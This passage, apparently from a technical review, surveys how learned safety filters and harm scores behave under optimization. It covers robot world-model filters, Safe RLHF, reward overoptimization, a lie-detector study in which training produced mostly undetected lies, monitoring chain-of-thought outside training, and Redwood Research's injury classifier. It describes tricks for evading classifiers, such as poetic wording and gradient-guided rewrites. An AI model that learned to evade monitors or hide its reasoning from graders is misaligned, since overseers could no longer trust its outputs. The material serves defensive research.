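UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. On a real Franka arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. Fewer of them failed with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. They say their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system.

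### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the networks can stay low even when all of them are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a simulated driving task. The car moved 1.5 times as fast in this zone as in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

Their own filter measures the world model's error directly, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. It then takes the lowest safety value among all states within a radius of the new prediction. This is also an optimization against a learned function, but it searches for the least safe state, so errors in the value function tend to make the robot too cautious. The radius grows with recent errors, up to a fixed maximum that keeps the search from going too far into states that could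 never occur.

In a simulation where a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, this filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the team changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under those changes.

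They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters.

The formal guarantee is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. For a 100-step run with the real arm's settings, it ensures only that, with at least 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius in at most 62% of the steps. Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive because it has to observe an error before it can widen the radius. If a plan fails at its first unfamiliar step, the filter may not have time to widen it.

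### The cost of refusing safe actions

A filter that refuses every action never passes a harmful one, so a filter's miss rate means little without its refusal rate. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured both rates in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

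The team first asked how many refusals the latent state itself makes necessary. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 99 safe actions and one hazard, a filter that gives one decision per cell must refuse all 100 to stop the hazard. To stop every recorded hazard, such a filter must therefore refuse at least the share of safe actions that fall in cells containing a hazard.

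This share was about 96% for the planner's own latent states and 95% for a world model that also learned from safety labels, but 45% for a separate network trained on the safety labels alone. The figures depend on cell size, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting refusals.

A trained classifier can make finer distinctions than the cells. Mootz and colleagues used conformal prediction to set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of hazards. At that threshold, the classifier refused 30% of safe actions with the planner's latent states, 32% with the jointly trained ones and 16% with the separate network. When they allowed only 0.2% of hazards, these refusal rates rose to 67%, 64% and 28%. When they allowed 20%, all three designs refused about 4% of safe actions.

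The 2% average also hid a blind spot in the filter on the planner's latent states, which accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 12% for the jointly trained design and 3% for the separate network. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's latent states barely recorded it. In 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, making the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. This filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

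Finally, the team ran a cross-entropy method planner with each filter. The first two columns cover the 109 episodes where the goal was reachable, and the other two cover all 150.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Never finished | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent states | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent states | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
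| Separate safety network | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate network as its filter, the planner was as successful as it was without one. The network prevented most collisions but allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters. Braking was a reliable fallback in this maze, but it would be less reliable for a delivery robot halfway across a road, where refusing a safe action can be dangerous.

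### Indifferent policies and planners that search through the filter

The protection a 2% miss rate gives depends on what proposes the actions. An indifferent policy proposes actions without using the filter's score or decisions. If its hazards resemble those in the calibration data, the filter misses about 2% of them. A planner that optimizes through the filter executes the best of many candidates that pass. If harmful plans tend to earn more reward, the planner's choices can be harmful far more often, as in the earlier example with the harm classifier.

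Seo and colleagues tested the first case. Their simulated policy learned the task with a mild penalty for failures but without the filter. The real arm followed either a fixed recording or a human operator, who could have learned to work around the filter. Cao and Bansal also used recordings and a policy trained separately from the filter.

Mootz and colleagues came closer to the second case, because their planner compared 300 action sequences at a time. But it ranked them only by how close they came to the goal, and the filter checked only the resulting plan. After each refusal, the ball braked and the planner searched again, so the planner got several attempts. If the filter missed a hazard 2% of the time, at least one of twenty independent attempts would get past it about a third of the time, though attempts from nearly the same position probably share most of the filter's error. The team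 calibrated the filter on random actions and left extending the calibration to a planner's proposals for future work.

None of the three studies therefore tested a filter against a planner that searched directly for plans the filter would pass. The solvers in constraint learning did optimize against learned limits, so their results are more relevant here, although they concern reactors, food and prices. The drone built by Nguyen and colleagues chose among routes that had passed its collision filter, but it had only 64 candidates.

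In two of the three robot studies, one optimizer, the filter's own fallback policy, did push against the learned safety value. This policy learns to choose the actions with the highest predicted safety, so it can favor actions whose danger the world model misses. Seo and colleagues observed this with LatentSafe, which overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and proposed unsafe ones as fallbacks. Their uncertainty penalty changes both which actions the filter rejects and which ones the fallback policy chooses, so the drop in failures from 30% to 20% doesn't show how much each change contributed.

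## What happens when language models are trained or selected by a harm score?

Language models usually become less harmful when developers train or select them by a harm score, at least at first. Human raters have confirmed this for toxic text and for dangerous advice. But the score becomes less reliable as optimization continues. In one experiment, training with a lie detector that missed too many lies produced a model that told undetected lies in most of its answers.

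Most of the robot filters in the previous section checked actions from a separate policy. Developers of language models often use the harm score to choose the response or to train the model.

### Choosing a response or changing the model

Best-of-n sampling with a harm score returns whichever of the n responses has the lowest predicted harm, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the score is part of the reward, so it changes the model.

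Both methods move the responses away from those of the original model. Researchers measure the distance with the KL divergence,

KL = E[log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))],

where π is the new model, π₀ is the original one, and the average covers responses y that the new model writes to prompts x. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new one favors responses that the original rarely wrote. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

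In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract β·KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty holds the model near that starting point, which also keeps its responses closer to the kind of text on which the harm score was accurate.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model for harm. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

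The cost model C(y, x) learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. Its training loss for a pair of responses is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂)),

where y₁ is the more harmful response, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the responses in the right order. The other two make zero the boundary, so a positive score means that the model predicts harm.

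The language model then trains on the Lagrangian objective that safe reinforcement learning uses for robots:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[R(y, x)] − λ(E[C(y, x)] + d).

R is the reward model, λ is again the self-adjusting multiplier, and the average cost has to stay below −d. Every cost here comes from C, whereas a robot that enters a forbidden zone gets a true cost from the environment. If C misses a kind of harm, nothing corrects it until people label new responses.

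Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score below zero, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. This lets low scores offset high ones. If nine responses score −2 and a tenth is harmful and scores +10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit for d = 0.5. A false negative with a very low score therefore passes, and it also lowers the average, so the model can produce other harmful responses and still meet the limit.

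The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. In each round, the current model generated three to six responses per prompt, crowdworkers labeled them, and the team trained a new reward model and a new cost model before the next stage of reinforcement learning. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that exposed its weaknesses, and added those prompts to the data. So each new cost model could learn from responses that the previous round of optimization had produced.

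The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45% after the third round, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Because people made these judgments, the improvement can't be an artifact of the cost model's scores. The team tried seven fixed penalty weights in place of the moving multiplier, and none gave as good a balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. But they did not compare the result with that of three rounds using an unchanged cost model, so it's unclear how much the new labels contributed.

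The first cost model classified 95.6% of its test responses correctly, the second 84.5% and the third 85.9%. The drop probably reflects harder cases, since obviously harmful responses had become rarer and the data now included the attack prompts. The drop doesn't show how far the language model had exploited the first cost model. Measuring that would require scoring the second round's responses with the first cost model and comparing the scores with the new human labels.

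Later methods have mostly changed the constraint or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. That paper also describes HC-RLHF, a successor that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. If this guarantee applies to predicted cost, it protects against unlucky sampling but not against the cost model's mistakes.

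### True reward rises, then falls

A round can safely run only until further optimization starts to do damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens for reward models that predict which response people prefer. Because human labels would have been too expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses instead. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

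The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence (not the safety limit of the same name), the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

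According to the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, 43 times as many, the gold reward falls only slightly, to 1.16, but an engineer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Like the noise in the robot's cost estimates, it makes the scores misleading but doesn't make the choices worse on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the main cause is that optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

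Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

The second formula also suggests why new labels between rounds could help so much. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each starts with a new reward model, the total is

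k·(d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k.

The reward from a single round peaks at β·d, where α − β·log d = β. Three rounds covering the same total distance would give β·d·(1 + log 3), about 2.1 times as much. This assumes α and β stay the same and the distances can be summed across rounds, and the team did not test it. New rounds would leave the losses from ordinary noise unchanged.

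The gold model is another limitation because it has the same architecture as the proxies and may share errors with them that a person would notice. It also rates how well a response follows instructions, so the numbers don't carry over directly to harm.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again followed the formula for reinforcement learning, and correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. The mathematics tests by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, also show this pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

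### When the remaining alarms are false

A harm score can also lose its value because it overstates harm. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter model from writing insults, threats and other toxic text. They removed toxic documents from its training data, steered its internal states away from toxic text as it wrote, and filtered its output. The filter drew up to four samples and returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring one.

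The team scored the model's outputs with Perspective API, a widely used tool that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. When they combined all three methods, the chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts.

Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic on average. But among the continuations that still scored above 0.75, the share that raters found toxic fell as the methods became stronger, until most were false alarms. Many of these false alarms mentioned a minority. With the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

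This could happen even if the classifier were no worse than before. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If the developers reduce the toxic share to 0.5%, only 18% of the flagged texts are. The finding therefore isn't evidence that the model was producing toxic text that scored low. To look for such text, raters would have to read many low-scoring continuations, but Welbl and colleagues deliberately gave them more of the high-scoring ones.

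False alarms still do damage. Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting all text. The decline was greater for text about women than for text about men, and greater for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. The team doubted that lowering the automatic score further would make the text any less toxic to human readers.

### Honest or undetected

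In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the more worrying case, in which a model learns to produce outputs that a detector misses. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

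The detector was a simple classifier that used a language model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples. It then helped to label the rest, with simulated raters who liked a lie unless the detector flagged it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, the raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.)

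If the detector catches a fraction p of all lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

points on average. That exceeds the single point for the truth only if p is below one-third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore be honest even with a fairly poor detector.

The results depended on the training method. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. When it caught 57%, a random lie was worth only 0.3 points, but 93% of the answers were lies, and almost all scored below the detector's threshold. The share of lies changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

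With DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, fewer than 25% of answers were lies at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration, because GRPO gives the model direct feedback on which of its own lies succeed. DPO is still not safe in general, because the 2024 study found that it overoptimizes.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to roughly 90% undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed the same vague template. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

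A company trying to save its reviewers' time could end up with the weaker detector. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a threshold that flagged one truthful answer in 1,000, and 91% at a threshold that flagged one in 100.

The detector always used the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only through its wording. The evasion was also incomplete, because many of the lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

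These exact thresholds probably apply only to this dataset, its simulated raters and models with up to 8 billion parameters. A stronger reward model generally led to more lying. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, so Cundy and Gleave don't predict which effect would be larger.

### Keeping a detector out of training

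Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a detector out of the training signal and using it only to monitor the model. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are lies, and a detector catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers. If the model has not adapted to the detector, only about 2.5% of the answers that pass are lies. If training has taught the model to tell only lies the detector misses, about 20% of the answers that pass are lies, so passing is almost no evidence that an answer is truthful.

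OpenAI recommends such a separation for the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI advises against letting automated graders, the models whose scores determine the reward, see the chain of thought, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Otherwise a model could earn reward by leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Earlier experiments have found that models can learn to avoid detection by a monitor that affects their reward. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring that can pause a training run.

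Developers can break the separation by accident. Graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI published evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behavior, both during training and before deployment.

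Developers also select models by a held-out detector's score if they discard every model it flags and train another. A few such attempts are a far smaller search than thousands of training steps, but they still favor models whose faults the detector misses. A held-out detector may also share blind spots with the one used in training. Welbl and colleagues filtered with one classifier and evaluated with another, but both had learned from online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

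Developers who keep the detector out of training can't use it to teach the model, so they give up a way to reduce expert labeling. Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers would send 5,450 answers to expert reviewers, and 4,500 of those would be lies. Reviewers who read 5,450 answers at random would find about 270 lies. Cundy and Gleave confirm that using the detector for labeling reduces the number of expert labels needed for an honest model, as long as the model doesn't adapt to the detector.

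Developers who keep the monitor out of training also give up a way to correct bad reasoning. If a model reaches an acceptable answer by cheating and only its chain of thought reveals this, a grader that isn't given the reasoning will reward the cheating. A monitor can alert the developers, but they then have to fix the task or the grader, because penalizing the reasoning would make the monitor part of training again.

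Developers can recover part of the benefit by using one lie detector for labeling and reserving another for monitoring. Cundy and Gleave recommend this extra monitoring even when the first detector catches more than 90% of lies and a strong KL penalty keeps the model close to an honest starting point.

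## How much did adversarial training improve Redwood Research's injury classifier?

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find an injury that Redwood Research's classifier missed. It did not measurably reduce the number of injuries the classifier missed in ordinary text, and a researcher still found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes.

Keeping a detector out of training, as in the previous section, prevents a model from adapting to it but doesn't fix the detector's existing blind spots. Developers try to remove those with adversarial training. They look for inputs the detector gets wrong, label them correctly and train the detector on them.

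### A story generator and its filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would never produce one particular kind of harmful output. They chose the task of continuing a story without injuring any characters because ordinary people could judge the results. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on fan fiction, was given three sentences and generated a fourth. A 304-million-parameter classifier then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times, a procedure called rejection sampling.

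An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did news that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The team trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt and a completion. About 10% were injurious. When labelers were unsure, the team treated the snippet as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

The team then looked for the lowest threshold that barely reduced the quality of the stories. Raters compared filtered and unfiltered completions, and the team required high confidence that raters would prefer the filtered one at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. The team chose thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, depending on the version of the classifier, so a completion passed only if the classifier rated it at least about 99.8% likely to be safe. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless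 completions, yet raters preferred its output about 49% of the time.

Such a strict threshold reduced quality only slightly because most stories can continue in many equally good ways. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler guessed that the same caution would reduce quality more in a task with fewer good options.

### Three rounds of attack

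In the first round, contractors wrote snippets in a web interface that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, changing names and details. The team discarded paraphrases that the classifier rejected, and people labeled the rest.

In the third round, contractors rewrote injurious snippets using two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, as measured by the size of the gradient at each word. The other listed plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractors did by hand much of what a planner does automatically, but they also had to keep the injury in the text.

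The paper includes one such attack step by step. The starting text described a soldier who expected to search through more than a hundred bodies. Over 23 minutes, edits to the text lowered the classifier's score from 0.67 to 0.002. At a score of 0.0026, the text still contained about a hundred "mummified rotting bodies", but most of the words around them had changed.

After each round, the team trained a new version of the classifier on all the data collected so far. The team removed one ordinary snippet for every attack snippet it added, so that differences between the versions would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

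| Version | Snippets added | Share of them labeled injurious | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 2 | 3.0 |
| Manual attacks added | 1,492 | 46% | 3 | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases added | 12,514 | 21% | 2 | 3.4 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites added | 4,904 | 62% | 2 | 2.2 |

### No measurable change on ordinary text

The last two columns come from 100,033 new snippets that the team drew at random. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries among them. These counts are too small to reveal even a halving of the miss rate. At looser thresholds, where misses were more common, the team again saw no meaningful difference between versions.

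Together, the four versions of the classifier missed only four different snippets, and the researchers considered just one of those clearly injurious. Only the final classifier caught it. That is encouraging, but it is one example, and the final classifier missed a more ambiguous snippet that the other three had caught.

The failure rate of the whole system also depends on how often the generator proposes an injury. A violent prompt may need many draws before the filter accepts a completion, and each draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave each accepted test snippet a weight w = 1/p, where p is the share of 100 fresh completions of the same prompt that the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is

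Σ w·c / Σ w,

where c is 1 if the accepted completion contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't.

The weighting can matter a great deal. Suppose the classifier misses 0.08% of injurious completions and accepts 75% of harmless ones. If 2.4% of a prompt's possible completions are injurious, about 3 in 100,000 accepted completions contain an injury. If 95% are injurious, about 2 in 100 do, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

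By this estimate, the final system failed 2.2 times per 100,000 completions, compared with 3.0 for the baseline. The 95% intervals are 0 to 5.6 and 0 to 7.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The team warned that the true rates could be substantially higher, because its sample may have missed a few failures with large weights. The team had also accidentally trained the generator mostly on stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, because of how it had sorted its files. Ziegler told Filan that the test may therefore have covered a narrow range of injuries.

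Without a filter, about 2.4% of the completions contained an injury. Almost all of the reduction came from the baseline classifier and its strict threshold, before any adversarial training.

### Twice as long to find a failure

The time an attacker needs to find a failure is a more informative measure for a classifier that almost never fails on random text. The team assigned contractors a different version of the classifier each day without telling them which. It then divided the total time spent on each version by the number of successful attacks. Other contractors confirmed that the submitted snippets were injurious.

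| Attack | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The intervals in parentheses don't overlap, so adversarial training clearly made these attacks harder. Training on the manual attacks and paraphrases also made tool-assisted attacks slower, even before the training data included any tool-assisted rewrites.

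The final classifier stopped most of the attacks on earlier versions, while the attacks on the final classifier worked almost as well on those earlier versions. Its remaining failures were therefore mostly old blind spots that adversarial training had not removed, rather than new ones it had created.

Time to failure depends on the attackers' skill, tools and goals. Doubling it is a modest gain against an attacker who can search much faster. If software could do the same work a hundred times as fast as a contractor, it would need 16 seconds to find a failure instead of 8.

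The measure also counts all failures equally. Contractors were successful with any snippet that counted as an injury, and many of their snippets were ambiguous. In a typical attack on the final classifier, a character's remark implied that the person she was talking to had cut someone's throat the day before. A communication error had removed the "Unsure" option from the labels for the test, so labelers had to call borderline snippets either injurious or harmless. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier version, without knowing which version each had fooled, and found the attacks on later versions somewhat less severe. With so few snippets and one rater, this is weak evidence that training had removed the worst failures.

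### The reassessment of September 2022

A few months after announcing the results, Redwood Research wrote in a reassessment that the tone of its announcement had been too positive. The group had hoped to build a system that never failed, as far as anyone could tell, but fell well short.

One reason was a new attack by a member of the team, who used the rewriting tool to produce a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he "died instantly". The classifier scored it 0.001, below even the strict thresholds. The attack took around 40 minutes, longer than the contractors' average of 26 minutes, but that average included many borderline injuries, and this injury was unambiguous.

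Several of these attacks followed the same pattern. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes snippets that open with a gentle romantic scene, mention a gruesome death in a few words and then switch to another kind of text, such as advertising. The post suggests that the classifier had so many other ways to categorize the text that the violence hardly affected its score.

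Redwood also found that the classifier did poorly on the kind of attack it had trained on. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although by Redwood's count 79% of the rewrites in the training set were injurious. (The paper's figure is 62%, and the higher one may include snippets labeled "Unsure".) Redwood attributed the poor fit to small models that could not learn much from about 6,000 human-written attacks.

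This is consistent with the paper's report that the classifier caught nearly all held-out examples of the attacks it had trained on, because the filter's threshold is very low. If training raises the score of an injurious snippet from 0.001 to 0.01, a filter with a threshold of 0.0018 will reject it. But the classifier still rates the snippet as 99% likely to be harmless, so it can hardly have learned to recognize the injury.

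### Telltale signs

Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing "telltale signs" of the attacks. The classifier could have learned to flag text that looked like an attack without getting better at detecting injuries in other text.

The attacks probably had a recognizable style. Surge AI, a data-labeling company that supplied contractors, describes two strategies the contractors used repeatedly. One was to say that something had to happen to prevent an injury, and then say that it didn't happen. In Surge AI's example, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was to describe injuries poetically, for example by calling blood a "wine-colored wetness". The word-replacement tool made the writing odder still, because it favored whatever words lowered the score, however strange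 the sentence became.

The training data also rewarded a classifier for detecting this style, because about 10% of the ordinary training snippets were injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. Recognizing a rewrite therefore multiplies the odds of an injury by about 15, even if the classifier uses no information about the events in the story. That can be enough to push a snippet over a rejection threshold near 0.0018, since a snippet that would otherwise score 0.0003 would score about 0.004. This would explain how the classifier could reject known attacks while still rating them as almost certainly harmless.

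Redwood did not test this suspicion. It could have used the same tool to rewrite harmless scenes and checked whether the classifier rejected them more often than ordinary harmless text. The unchanged results on random snippets fit the suspicion, but there were too few misses for a real improvement to show up. The success against earlier attacks doesn't confirm it or rule it out either, because contractors may have used similar strategies against every version.

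If the suspicion is right, the gain may not carry over to a planner, because its plans need not look like the attacks. Suppose the delivery company's engineers collect examples of the glass door by steering the robot toward it by hand, with jerky movements. The collision predictor could learn that jerky routes are dangerous. It would then do well on new examples from the same engineers but might miss a planner's smooth route through the same door. A planner that minimizes the predictor's score would tend to remove the jerkiness, because a smoother route gets a lower score and is just as likely to hit the glass.

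Redwood proposed retraining the classifier more often to fix this. Once the classifier rejects anything that looks like an attack, attackers have to write failures that look like ordinary text, and only those failures force it to learn what counts as an injury. The team expected much more capable systems to have the same problem if the attacks on them were too weak.

### Why the team did not call it a negative result

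A negative result would be evidence that adversarial training can't produce a reliable classifier on such a task, but Redwood argued that its own choices could explain the failure just as well.

The instructions to contractors were one such choice. The team told them to lower the classifier's score as much as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to write an injury that barely counted as one. The classifier therefore saw few blatant failures during training, and it's not surprising that some survived. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites with its best tools, so contractors could repeat a successful trick many times. Retraining frequently on small batches would have forced them to look for new ones.

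Another problem was that the task defined injury so broadly that a small model would often miss an injury because it did not understand the story, as with the timer and the crate. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But Redwood was mainly interested in AI systems that cause harm deliberately and skillfully, and it would have learned little about those from larger models' better reading comprehension. For future work, it wanted tasks that only a capable system could fail, such as avoiding vivid descriptions of injury.

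These are good reasons not to generalize from the failure, but they don't show that a better-run experiment would have succeeded, and Redwood didn't claim that they did. It concluded that nobody should expect to achieve robustness in a difficult setting while making many mistakes.

Accidental failures matter more for planning than they did for Redwood, because a planner can exploit a false negative whatever its cause. Early in the project, Redwood Research did not count a miss as a failure if the generator also seemed not to understand that someone had been hurt. A robot that drives into a glass door because it didn't recognize the glass has made the same kind of mistake, but the collision is still a failure.

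### Random samples and deliberate search

The experiment measured the classifier both with and without contractors searching for its failures. In the ordinary test, the generator was not optimized to get past the filter, because the team had not trained it on the classifier's scores. Ziegler told Filan that the attack times were meant to show how hard it would be for a generator to get something past the filter if it tried.

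Failures of the final classifier were much faster to find with the rewriting tool than by random sampling. In random samples, about one accepted completion in 45,000 contained an injury, so a person who took 10 seconds to read each one would need about 125 hours on average to find a failure. Contractors using the rewriting tool took 26 minutes, or about one-290th of the time. The comparison is rough because the failure rate is uncertain and the contractors' snippets were often borderline, but the assumed reading speed alone can't explain such a large difference.

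Neither figure is an estimate of how often a planner would cause harm. The random test is probably too optimistic because it involves no search. The attack test may be too pessimistic because the attackers deliberately kept the injury in the text, while a generator optimized only for a low score can get one by writing something harmless. In an Astral Codex Ten test using a scene with a nuclear bomb, the only completion that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. Ziegler expected that filtering a long story sentence by sentence would eventually make it boring.

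In 2021, Redwood Research planned a second step after the filter that would have tested an actual optimizer. Reinforcement learning would train the generator to produce safe completions by itself, probably with the classifier as the reward model. The team never carried out this step. The experiment relied instead on human attackers, whose strategies were limited, and many of their snippets were ones the generator would hardly ever write.

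An optimized generator would have searched far more widely, since a training run can score hundreds of thousands of completions. The failures it found would also have come from the generator's own range of text instead of the contractors' tricks, so a classifier that relied on telltale signs of those tricks would have lost that advantage. The rest of the reward would have determined whether the generator learned to write undetected injuries or merely dull sentences. If readers preferred exciting stories and violence made them exciting, training would favor violent sentences that the classifier passed. Cundy and Gleave later saw this with lies, which their simulated raters liked unless the detector caught them.

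The team tried and failed to train a language model as an automatic attacker. No program could check whether a snippet really contained an injury, so the researchers rewarded snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, since at least one had to be wrong. The error was often a false alarm, and the attacker kept producing similar snippets.

A planner doesn't face this difficulty because it needs only the classifier's score, while an attacker who wants training data must also know which low-scoring snippets are injurious. The work of checking therefore falls entirely on the defenders. To compare the baseline with the final classifier, the team would have had to train a generator against each and pay people to label samples of the accepted completions during training. If the final classifier's generator had produced fewer injuries at the same story quality, that would have meant adversarial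 training helped against an optimizer as well as against contractors.

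## Does adversarial training survive a new search?

Adversarial training usually makes the next search harder without stopping it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Go, where newly trained attackers found ways to beat every defended program. World models did better on simple simulated tasks. With adversarially trained world models, a planner that ran a new search solved more than 90% of the problems on three tasks.

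The important test is to train the predictor on known failures, freeze it, and then run a new search against it. Catching the old failures is weak evidence that the training worked, because a planner can search for new ones. Redwood had contractors search for new failures in each version of the injury classifier, but it didn't run an optimizer against any of them.

### Training against the worst plan

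The standard way to write adversarial training is as a min-max problem. For a harm predictor with weights θ, it is

min over θ: E[max over a: L(ĉ_θ(s, a), c(s, a))],

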